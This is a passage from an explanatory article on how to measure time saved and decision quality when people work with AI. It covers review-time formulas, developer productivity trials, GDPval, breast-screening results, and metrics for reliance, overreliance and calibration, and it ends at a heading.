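The task takes 60 minutes without AI. With AI, the novice finishes in half that time and the expert saves about a quarter. If we also count missed errors, the expert saves 13.5 minutes and the novice saves nothing. The novice finishes sooner only because they redo fewer of the drafts that need it.

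Rearranging the formula shows when a draft is worth requesting:

pt > r + (1 − p)m(c − t)

The left side is the time saved by good drafts, and the right side is the time spent on review plus the extra time lost by missing an error instead of catching it. With these numbers, the condition is 30 > 15 + 30m, so the AI saves time for anyone who misses fewer than half of the bad drafts.

These calculations assume that people make no mistakes when they work alone, which underestimates the time they need. If they err with probability e and each error adds c minutes, then working alone takes t + ec minutes, and this replaces t throughout. Suppose the expert errs in 5% of unaided tasks and the novice in 20%. Working alone, the expert needs 66 minutes and the novice 84. With the AI, they need about 49 and 66, so the novice now saves 18 minutes, slightly more than the expert's 17. An evaluator who checks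 the AI-assisted work for errors but assumes the unaided work is correct could therefore reject a tool that helps novices most.

Reviewing drafts can waste time. Sending every draft out unread loses an average of (1 − p)c per task, here 60 minutes, so the novice's 15-minute review saves no time. If 98% of drafts were good, sending them unread would lose only 2.4 minutes per task, and even the expert would save time by not reviewing. An evaluator would first have to establish that 98%, which takes about 150 checked drafts with no errors, because n error-free drafts give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

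Lijo encountered this situation with current models. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, wrote 140 financial briefs with no natural errors. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed 20 of them line by line and corrected nothing. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

### How long to check

The formula treats r and m as separate numbers, but a longer review normally catches more errors. Lijo borrows a model from the theory of searching for hidden objects, in which m = e^(−r/κ) and κ is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. The expert above, who misses 5% of bad drafts after 15 minutes, has a κ of about 5 minutes. The next table shows what happens if this expert reviews for less or more time.

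| Review (minutes) | Time on the clock | Drafts that go out with an error | Total if a miss costs 2 hours | Total if a miss costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.0 | 18.4% | 46.0 | 134.3 |
| 9 | 34.0 | 8.3% | 44.0 | 83.6 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 2.5% | 46.5 | 58.4 |
| 20 | 49.5 | 0.9% | 50.5 | 54.9 |

Time pressure moves people up this table, toward shorter reviews, which lowers their recorded time. When a miss adds two hours, a deadline that cuts the review from 15 minutes to five does no harm overall. When a miss adds ten hours, the same deadline makes working with the AI take more than twice as long as working without it. The right amount of care depends on c, the number of hours counted for a miss, which the people affected should help set.

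In this model, the best review lasts κ ln((1 − p)(c − t)/κ) minutes, about 9 in the two-hour case and 20 in the ten-hour case. With reviews of this length, the share of all drafts that go out with an error is κ/(c − t), which does not depend on p. If the AI improved until 75% of its drafts were good, the best review in the two-hour case would fall from 9 minutes to 5.5, and 8.3% of drafts would still go out with an error. A better AI therefore saves time but does not reduce the share of errors that get through until it is good enough to use unchecked. Making errors easier to find, for example by linking each figure to its source, reduces both that share and the total time.

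That is a prediction about ideal reviewers, and nobody has yet tested it on people. Lijo tested a related prediction, that reviewers who trust the AI too much will work faster but do worse. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 30% of the drafts contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no errors got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer of the nine lines in the accounts, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. This is weak evidence about human reviewers, because few people at work are told explicitly how much time checking and errors will take.

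### Programmers who believed they were faster

In the best-known field trial of time savings, AI slowed programmers down, although they believed it had sped them up. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. When allowed to use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models of early 2025.

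Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. That estimate was off by about 40 percentage points, even though they had logged the hours themselves, task by task.

This trial timed more of the work than most do, including changes requested by the projects' own reviewers, who had high standards. Screen recordings showed that programmers with access to AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might well have helped on smaller or less familiar projects. This is consistent with a Google trial from the previous year, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024),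 which gave 96 engineers one set task and estimated that AI cut their time by 21%, though with a wide interval.

Even the 19% slowdown depends on how the times are averaged. Suppose AI doubles the time for a 10-minute task and cuts a 300-minute task to 200 minutes. The average of the two ratios shows a 33% slowdown, but the total time falls by 29%, from 310 minutes to 220. A manager paying for hours should prefer the second figure. Lijo re-analysed the trial's data and found that tasks took 19% longer by the geometric mean of the ratios, while total hours rose by 24%. Programmers also did each task only once, either with or without AI, so the share of tasks that AI sped up could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

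A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task times by 18% for those who had taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. Some participants ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not easily say how long any single task had taken.

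Asking people how much AI speeds them up is easy, but the first trial found a gap between belief and measurement, which is a good reason not to rely on their answers. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI, but only a 1.4- to twofold increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

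Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by setting the tasks themselves. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, they asked 50 product designers and 50 product managers to make three changes to a social media app. Half could use Figma Make, which edits designs in response to written requests. A moderator stopped the timer only when the design matched a reference image, so nobody could save time by handing in worse work.

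Among participants who finished the tasks, those with the AI took about 20% less time and rated the tasks 16% easier. Product managers gained the most, and the designers' overall time saving was not statistically significant. Leaving out people who did not finish could bias the comparison in either direction. The moderators compared how the designs looked, so they did not count untidy construction that a colleague would later have to fix. All four researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool.

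### Expert review in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval test consists of office tasks that professionals in 44 occupations created from their own work. When OpenAI released the test, it reported that leading models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) pointed out that this figure covers only the models' running time and the price of using them.

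*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of having an expert review a model's output. Across 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its version to the expert's 39% of the time.

| How an expert uses GPT-5 | Speed compared with working alone | Cost advantage |
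|---|---|---|
| Accepts every draft unread | 90 times faster | 474 times cheaper |
| Reviews one draft and redoes it if it falls short | 1.12 times faster | 1.18 times cheaper |
| Requests and reviews drafts until one is good enough | 1.39 times faster | 1.63 times cheaper |

The middle row applies the formula for an AI draft with m = 0, so the expert never misses a bad draft. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for an expert working alone. The last row gives the cost per acceptable result. A draft costs less than a dollar, but each review costs $86, and an expert who accepts 39% of drafts needs about 2.6 tries. That comes to roughly $222, compared with $361 for an expert working alone. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, reviewing one draft and redoing the failures would have taken longer than doing the task without the model.

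These estimates are calculated, not measured by timing people at work, and their assumptions could make the speedup look too small or too large. Experts are assumed to redo every task where the model's draft lost to the expert's version, although graders most often described GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable but weaker. Lijo calculates that the speedup would be 3.6 if every failed draft were trivial to fix. But the estimates also assume that experts catch every error, and they count catastrophic mistakes, about 3% of GPT-5's failures, the same as any other failure. The last row also assumes that each try has the same 39% chance of success, whatever the task. If the model can't do some tasks at all, an expert who keeps requesting drafts will spend 109 minutes on each draft and never get a usable result.

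Newer models do better. In later GDPval results, the best model matched or beat the experts about 74% of the time. If experts accepted every draft that was at least as good as their own work and nothing else changed, reviewing one draft per task would make them about 1.85 times faster. Even a flawless model would make them at most 3.6 times faster if the review still took 109 minutes.

### Fewer readings in breast screening

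The strongest clinical evidence on workload comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that followed patients long enough to find many of the missed cancers. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two readers and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women, and *Augmentation or erosion?* adds the detection rates and workload.

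| | Two readers | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | | 44% lower |

The second row is the closest to m in the formula, since the radiologists missed many of these cancers. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. They did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless cancers treated unnecessarily.

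"Workload" here means the number of readings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader. That makes an average of 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, or 45% fewer, which accounts for the whole saving even if each reading took as long as before. *ESR Essentials* describes an experiment in which AI improved radiologists' accuracy while the time per mammogram stayed about the same (146 and 149 seconds). If the AI's marks had made each reading in the Swedish trial 10% longer, the saving in hours would have been about 40%.

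Some work also moved to further tests. In an interim analysis, 2.2% of women in the AI group had to return for them, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After Denmark's screening programme introduced AI, however, the share of women called back fell by about a fifth, and reading workload fell by 33.5%. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* attributes such differences to the AI tool and how it fits into the screening process, so a hospital that gave the same AI to both of its readers should not expect to save 44%.

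### Reporting speed and accuracy together

AI made decisions both faster and more accurate in Sweden, but it often improves speed or accuracy at the expense of the other. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants did a task that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% reached the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right.

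Dividing the time saved by the added errors gives the break-even cost of an error:

(37.7 − 26.2) / (0.845 − 0.600) = 47 minutes

The AI saved time overall only if someone could discover and repair a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes, which is hard to believe when a client has already acted on bad advice. Readers who disagree can use their own estimate of the repair time without redoing the study. For the expert in the earlier example, the AI saves 16.5 minutes per task before repairs and errors get through in 2.5% of tasks, so the break-even time per missed error is 660 minutes. For the novice, it is 30/0.25, or 120 minutes, which equals the time lost to each missed error in that example.

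AI can also improve people's decisions while slowing them down. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, and their clinical reasoning scores rose by 6.5%. An evaluator who looked only at time would have rejected the system. When there is such a trade-off, the AI is worth using if an error costs more than the break-even cost. Nobody can calculate that cost for this trial, because it reported scores rather than error rates. Researchers who expect a trade-off should therefore count the decisions that would need correcting, as well as scoring quality.

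Studies should measure time and accuracy with the same people on the same cases. Otherwise, a study can report speed from easy cases and accuracy from hard ones. Timing only correct decisions leaves out slow, failed attempts that AI may have caused or prevented. Auditors should check work done with and without AI, without knowing which is which. Participants should work under the deadlines they would face in practice, since people with unlimited time may check far more carefully than they would on a busy ward. If the AI can interrupt people, the total should include the time they lose on other tasks.

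## Measuring reliance and trust case by case

Suppose a person makes 200 decisions, each with two possible answers. For each one, the person chooses an answer alone, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. If the AI's advice matches the person's first answer, the person keeps that answer. The results below are invented.

| Before the advice | Cases | Switched to the AI's answer | Right in the end |
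|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Only the person right | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Only the AI right | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **200** | **32** | **156** |

The person is right 70% of the time alone and 78% of the time with the AI's advice. The AI itself is right 80% of the time.

### What the advice changed

The gain of eight percentage points is the net result of good and bad changes, which Lee measures separately. AI-help is the share of all cases in which a wrong initial decision becomes right (24 of 200, or 12%). AI-harm is the share in which a right initial decision becomes wrong (8 of 200, or 4%). Missed help is the share in which the AI could have corrected the person but they didn't follow it (16 of 200, or 8%).

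Someone who chose the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would score 90%. The person scores 12 points less, losing eight through missed help and four through harm. Training the person to spot the AI's mistakes could therefore recover at most four points, because recovering the other eight depends on accepting more good advice.

Systems with the same final accuracy can do different amounts of harm. If the advice had led to 16 good switches and no bad ones, the person would still have scored 78%. A hospital that considers causing an error worse than failing to prevent one would prefer the system that led to no bad switches.

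Lee's formula for AI-harm counts every change from a right decision to a wrong one, whatever the AI advised. In the Barrett's trial, endoscopists abandoned a correct diagnosis 31 times, but in 11 of those cases the AI's advice had matched that diagnosis. These 11 are hard to blame on the AI, so an evaluator should count them separately.

### When accepting wrong advice pays

Many evaluators measure how often the final decision matches the AI's advice. In the example, the person chooses the AI's answer in 144 of the 160 cases where it is right (90%) and in 28 of the 40 where it is wrong (70%). The difference between these rates is 20 points. Lee calls this difference the reliance slope and treats a higher slope as a sign of better-calibrated reliance.

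The 70% acceptance rate for wrong advice overstates how much people over-relied on the AI. In 20 of the 28 cases where a person accepted wrong advice, they had already made the same mistake alone. The AI changed the person's mind for the worse in the other eight.

The person would also have scored higher by accepting all of the AI's advice, right or wrong. When the two disagreed, the AI was right 40 times and the person 20 times. The person rejected the AI's answer in 28 of these disagreements and was right in only 12 of them. To beat the AI, the person has to be right in more than half of the rejections. Because the AI is right twice as often when they disagree, the person must be more than twice as likely to keep their own answer when it is right as when it is wrong. Here the person kept 60% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones, which is only one and a half times as likely.

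The reliance slope can even rank people in the wrong order.

| What the person does | Matches right advice | Matches wrong advice | Reliance slope | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 70% |
| Decides as in the example | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 78% |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 80% |

Ignoring the AI gives the best slope and the worst accuracy, because two fairly accurate judges agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones, even when neither influences the other. Similarly, in the Barrett's trial, the slope fell from 18 points before the advice to 17 after it, although accuracy rose.

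Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that avoid this problem by counting only disagreements. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, here 24 of 40 cases, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their own answer when only they are right, here 12 of 20 cases, also 60%. An evaluator needs both ratios because someone who ignores the AI scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, while someone who always follows it scores the reverse.

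The endoscopists in the Barrett's trial switched to the AI's answer in 36% of the disagreements where it was right and 29% of those where it was wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They improved mainly because the AI was right in most of the disagreements, and there is little sign that they could tell when to follow it.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what to expect from people who can't tell right advice from wrong at all. If the AI is right in a share q of two-choice cases and such a person follows a share A of its advice, their expected accuracy is

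(1 − q) + (2q − 1)A.

With an 80% accurate AI, this is 20% plus 0.6 times A, so following more advice always raises the score. The person in the example follows 86% of the advice and would score about 72% if they chose at random which advice to follow. They actually score 78%, so they have some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not enough to beat the AI's 80%.

The formula also shows why higher accuracy may not mean better judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half the advice of a 70% accurate AI at random, and so score 50%. One explanation leads them to follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another leads them to follow 90%, and all the advice they reject is correct. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%, but the first helps people recognise good advice, while the second only makes them more compliant.

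### One set of decisions, five rates of overreliance

Researchers use "overreliance" for different counts and divide them by different totals, so the rate in the 200-case example ranges from 4% to 70%.

| Counted as overreliance | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 28 final decisions that match wrong advice | 40 pieces of wrong advice | 70% |
| 8 switches to wrong advice | 20 cases with only the person right | 40% |
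| 28 final decisions that match wrong advice | 200 cases | 14% |
| 8 switches to wrong advice | 60 disagreements | 13% |
| 8 switches to wrong advice | 200 cases | 4% |

Raees and Papangelis give the fourth version as the standard formula, although their review also covers experiments that use others. With different formulas, a rate of 70% in one study and 13% in another may describe identical behaviour, so studies should publish the counts as well as the rates.

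Raees and Papangelis trace some of this confusion to three views of appropriate reliance. Under the traditional view, used in ten of their 22 experiments, people should end up with the AI's answer when it is right and with a different one when it is wrong. With only two possible answers, that is the same as being right, so "appropriate reliance" in the example equals the final accuracy, 78%. This view also treats the AI as the cause of the 20 mistakes that the person had already made alone.

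The appropriateness view, which is Schemmer and colleagues' approach, was also used in ten experiments and covers only the 60 disagreements. The dominance view, used in two experiments, classifies every case by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or detrimental. It counts the shared mistakes but separates them from the eight mistakes the person made only after seeing the advice.

The appropriateness view is the most useful for judging the person, because it separates their response to advice from the accuracy they already had. But it doesn't cover the 20 shared mistakes, which a hospital can't ignore. These may be the most dangerous cases, since nobody has a reason to look again when the person and the AI agree.

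### Lee's four families of measures

Lee groups such measures into four families according to what an evaluator wants to know.

| Family | Question | In the 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | What happened? | 78% right, 12 points below the best of both |
| Reliance and interaction | How did the person use the AI? | Switched in 60% of the cases with only the AI right |
| Safety and harm | What went wrong? | 4% harm, 8% missed help |
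| Learning and readiness | What changed over time? | Unknown without the order of the cases |

The safety family also covers events that accuracy doesn't measure, such as near misses, which are high-risk cases where the AI was wrong but the final decision was right. Lee also proposes that organisations count how often people reverse a decision after review, how often they refer a case to someone senior, and how often they fail to do so when the rules require it.

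Learning metrics are the least familiar family, and they can change our assessment of a system. Suppose the 200 cases came in two blocks of 100, with the same mix of cases and an 80% accurate AI in each.

| | First 100 cases | Last 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when only the AI is right | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Switches when only the person is right | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Reliance slope | 7.5 points | 32.5 points |
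| Final accuracy | 74% | 82% |

Over all 200 cases the person does worse than the AI, but by the second block they do better. The slope is more informative here than in the earlier comparison, because the person's answers overlap with the AI's equally in both blocks. But with so few cases of each kind, a change this large could be luck. An evaluator would need many more people, and should randomise the order of the cases so that the later ones aren't easier.

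Lee also recommends checking whether an improvement lasts until a later session (retention) and whether it carries over to other tasks or to a new version of the model (transfer). Another check is whether people who catch the AI in a mistake reject only that piece of advice or become more careful with similar cases afterward.

Lee suggests different remedies for different results. People who accept too much wrong advice would practise on a selection of the AI's failures and be told where not to use it, while those who miss a lot of helpful advice would see examples of the AI being right. Lee presents no new data to show that these remedies work, and doesn't say how well someone must score before they are ready to use an AI system on real cases.

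### Agreement and influence among clinicians

In the 200 cases, the person and the AI agree 70% of the time before the advice and 86% afterwards. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), adjust both figures for chance agreement and call the difference the influence index. If the person and the AI each give the two answers equally often, they would be expected to agree half the time by chance. Their agreement is 40% of the way from that level to perfect agreement before the advice and 72% afterwards, so the index is 0.32.

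Campagner and colleagues also compare bad responses to advice with good ones. Their measure of automation bias is the odds of switching to wrong advice divided by the odds of rightly rejecting it. Self-anchoring bias is the odds of rejecting right advice divided by the odds of rightly switching to it. They calculate the odds over all cases, so the example gives

automation bias = (8/192) / (12/188) = 0.65

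self-anchoring bias = (16/184) / (24/176) = 0.64.

A value above 1 means that the bad response is more common than the good one.

They applied these measures to four studies of medical diagnosis and report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, though their figures for the separate studies add up to 314 clinicians. All the clinicians made an initial decision before seeing the advice, which came from a simulated AI in every study except the one on X-rays.

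| | Endoscopy | Spine X-rays | Heart traces (ECG) | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |

The clinicians who read X-rays and those who read MRI scans agreed with the AI about equally often, but the AI influenced only the X-ray readers.

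Campagner and colleagues conclude that the MRI radiologists ignored correct advice too often, and suggest an information campaign about the technology's potential. That seems premature. On their own, the radiologists were right 79% of the time and the simulated AI 80%, so when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Radiologists who couldn't tell when the AI was right in these disagreements would have gained almost nothing by switching to its answer more often.

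They also report that the radiologists needed 19 AI-assisted diagnoses to avoid one mistake, but a direct count gives roughly 90. The radiologists changed 6% of their diagnoses, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by 18% of all changes, so the net gain was about 1% of diagnoses. The published figure comes from a formula that compares the gain with how much accuracy varied between radiologists, so it can look good when that variation is small.

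In the ECG study, novices changed their diagnosis in 25% of cases after seeing the advice, compared with 6% for experts. The novices' odds of being right doubled, while the experts' improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Self-anchoring bias was 0.51 for novices and 3.80 for experts. In the X-ray study, residents also gained more than senior colleagues, but that study had only seven participants, split into three groups.

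The endoscopy study, by far the largest, found almost no difference between specialists and trainees. Specialists changed their minds in 8% of cases and trainees in 9%, and both groups improved by the same amount. Campagner and colleagues want to match the type of AI to the user's profile, for instance by showing novices how uncertain the advice is, but their largest study gives little reason to match by job title.

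Some of Campagner and colleagues' other comparisons need caution. They report that novices changed their diagnosis in 25% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 25%. The ECG study contained only about 420 cases, so the interval should have been about eight points wide even if all of them had come from novices. They also warn that they did not correct for making many comparisons, and advise other researchers to choose a few measures in advance.

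They also found that explanations did not help and sometimes made reliance worse. However, the ECG study is weak evidence against good explanations, because clinicians saw the explanation only after they had had a chance to act on the advice, and the researchers had deliberately made 40% of the explanations wrong or not fully relevant.

### Why trust scores predict behaviour poorly

Most researchers who count decisions also collect subjective ratings of some kind from participants, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Five experiments used a questionnaire on trust in automation, which measures whether people believe the system will do its task reliably, and four used a simpler trust rating.

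A trust score usually covers the whole system, whereas reliance varies from case to case. The person in the example switched in 32 of the 60 disagreements, and no single score could predict which ones. Besides time pressure, Schoeffer and colleagues list perceived risk and self-confidence among the reasons people's reliance may not match their trust. A physician may sincerely report high trust in an AI system and still ignore it in the most critical cases.

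People may also base their trust on poor evidence. Someone who never learns the right answers can judge an AI only by how often it agrees with them. In the example, that person would see agreement in 70% of cases and underestimate the AI, which is right in 80%. The 20 shared mistakes would also strengthen their trust, because they would count as agreement. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) cites an experiment by Lu and Yin in which agreement strongly affected people's reliance when they had little information about the AI's accuracy.

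Asking people how many of the next 20 cases they expect the AI to get right is a better way to measure trust, because the answer can be compared directly with the AI's accuracy. Asking separately about easy and hard cases would show whether they know where the AI is weak.

### Confidence and correctness

Eight of the 22 experiments asked people how confident they were in their own decisions. Confidence affects reliance because someone who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to accept a correction. Lee proposes a calibration gap to measure how well confidence matches correctness. Each decision is scored 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the gap is the average distance between each decision's score and the person's stated confidence in it.

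This formula can favour overconfidence. Suppose the person in the example, who is right 78% of the time, states 78% confidence in every decision. Their average confidence matches their accuracy, but their gap is 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.34. If they stated 100% confidence every time, their gap would be only 0.22.

Squaring each distance before averaging ranks the two correctly, with 0.17 for the honest answers and 0.22 for the overconfident ones. The usual calibration check for models also works here, but both methods need confidence expressed as a probability. In the MRI study, radiologists rated their confidence from 1 to 6, so it is impossible to tell whether a 5 is too high for someone who is right 78% of the time.

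### Calibration as a distance

Henrique and Santos replace questionnaires with a measure based on results, and they use "trust" to mean observed reliance. Their trust calibration distance is the reward that perfect decisions would have earned minus the reward the person and the AI actually earned together.

They tried to reduce this distance with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the results of its repeated choices which option works best in which circumstances. Before each decision, the algorithm received information about the case and the opinions of the person and the AI. It then estimated the best answer and labelled any opinion that matched this estimate as one to trust.

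One test used recorded decisions by 21 endoscopists who had diagnosed bowel growths from video. Each diagnosis earned a point if right and lost one if wrong, so perfect decisions would have earned 8,619 points.

| Who decided | Points | Distance from perfect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists alone | 5,229 | 3,390 | 80% |
| Endoscopists with AI | 5,979 | 2,640 | 85% |
| AI alone | 6,303 | 2,316 | 87% |
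| Best bandit algorithm | 7,858 | 761 | 96% |

The improvement is striking, but Henrique and Santos ran the algorithm on existing data. No endoscopist saw its recommendations, so the result does not show that people would follow them. People who ignore good advice from one AI system might also ignore a second system's recommendation to accept that advice.

The algorithm also received the right answer immediately after each case, whereas a hospital may wait days for a laboratory result or never get one. Endoscopists had judged each of the 504 videos about 17 times, so the algorithm may partly have learned to recognise particular growths. The choice of algorithm mattered too. Another bandit earned only 4,380 points on the same data, fewer than the endoscopists did alone, and the best algorithm was different for each of the three datasets Henrique and Santos tested.

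The name "trust calibration distance" is also misleading, because part of the distance has nothing to do with trust. In the 200-case example, with one point for each right decision, the distance would be 44, but 20 of those points come from cases where both the person and the AI were wrong, so choosing better between them would not recover those points. The bandit could recover some of them only because it also used information about the case itself, which let it reach answers that neither the person nor the AI had given.

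### Benefits that these measures miss

All these measures treat advice as something a person either accepts or rejects. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that this leaves out much of what makes AI useful in medicine. They call the usual focus on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance a "TRAP", after the initials.

Part of their objection is that clinicians often use only some of what an AI recommends. A physician may follow the parts of a suggested treatment plan that seem urgent and leave the rest, and recording that decision as "accepted" or "rejected" would misdescribe it. The AI's task may also be a small part of the physician's job. A wrong diagnosis from an AI might still prompt a physician to order a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient, but most experiments would record only that the AI had misled the physician.

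People also use AI in ways nobody planned. Clinicians may use an AI's explanation to talk to a patient or to justify a decision to a colleague, even if it doesn't improve the decision. But advice that looks helpful in an experiment may be useless in a hospital if it appears after the physician has ordered the treatment.

Evaluators can meet part of this objection with better counting. For decisions about quantities, researchers have long used the weight of advice:

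weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|

If a physician plans a dose of 10 mg, the AI recommends 20 mg and the physician settles on 14 mg, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.4. This weight measures partial use but not whether the change was an improvement, so the evaluator also has to compare both doses with the best one. Evaluators can split a treatment plan into the drug, the dose and the monitoring, and count help and harm separately for each. Campagner and colleagues also count changes in confidence when the decision stays the same. This is reasonable, but under their formula a correct AI would get no credit when the clinician is already fully confident, because that confidence can't increase.

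An evaluator can also check for possible benefits of wrong advice. Suppose the eight harmful switches in the example were diagnoses, and further tests corrected six of them before treatment. The lasting harm would fall from 4% of cases to 1%, though the tests would add their own cost and risk. If the tests corrected none, the figure would remain 4%. *Over-Relying on Reliance* is a position paper and does not measure how often such corrections happen, so we can't assume that they cancel out the harm.

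The objection is strongest for open-ended work with generative AI. As Raees and Papangelis point out, researchers have developed most reliance measures for tasks with a fixed set of answers, and a draft letter or a list of ideas may have no single right version. Sivaraman and colleagues still want to keep the existing measures, but they want evaluators to decide first what role the AI will play, and then to test it in conditions as close as possible to real work. If the AI proposes diagnoses, evaluators should still count how often it corrects physicians and how often it misleads them. If it helps physicians explain a diagnosis, evaluators should find out whether patients understood it.

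## Measuring what poor reliance costs

In the 200-case example, the person switched to the AI's answer in eight cases where it was wrong and rejected it in 16 where it was right. All three views of reliance that Raees and Papangelis describe judge these decisions by whether the advice turned out to be right. But nobody can always tell good advice from bad, so an evaluator also needs to know how much better the person could have done with the information available.

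*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, a 2024 paper by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, shows how to calculate the loss from poor reliance. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's initial decision and the AI's advice, and who knows how often each of the two is right in similar cases. The ideal decision-maker has to choose one of the two answers, so the 20 cases where both are wrong don't count as a loss.

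### Two kinds of loss

Suppose that, based on the features of each case, 40 of the 60 disagreements are routine and 20 are unusual. The last row shows one way the person's 32 switches could have been distributed across these cases.

| | Routine | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 40 | 20 |
| AI right | 36 | 4 |
| Person right | 4 | 16 |
| Person switched to the AI's answer | 25 | 7 |

The reliance level is the chance that the person follows the AI when the two disagree, here 32 of 60, or 53%. The rational baseline is the score of whichever does better alone, which is the AI's 80%. The rational benchmark is the score from making the best choice between the two in each kind of case. Following the AI in routine cases and the person in unusual ones gives 36 + 16 = 52 right answers when they disagree. Adding the 120 cases where both are right brings the total to 172 of 200, or 86%.

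Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman also calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did. The ideal decision-maker would make all 32 switches in routine cases and expect 28.8 of them to be right. Keeping the person's answer would add 0.8 right answers in the other eight routine cases and 16 in the unusual ones. This brings the total to 165.6, or 82.8%.

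| | Disagreements in which the AI is followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always following the AI (baseline) | 60 | 80% |
| Best choice in each case (benchmark) | 40 | 86% |
| Best choices at the person's reliance level | 32 | 82.8% |
| The person | 32 | 78% |

Reliance loss is the score lost by following the AI too often or too seldom, here 86 − 82.8, or 3.2 percentage points. Discrimination loss is the score lost by following it in the wrong cases, here 82.8 − 78, or 4.8 points. The person scored 12 points less than someone who always picked the right answer when either the person or the AI had it, but four of those points were unattainable for anyone who knew only whether a case was routine or unusual.

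The framework divides both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is six points here, giving 0.53 and 0.80. These add up to more than 1 because the person did worse than the baseline. Dividing by a very small gap makes small losses look large, so evaluators should report the losses in points as well.

Measuring the loss in points also shows when the level of reliance hardly matters, as with the MRI radiologists, who were right about as often as the AI when the two disagreed.

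### What a designer should change

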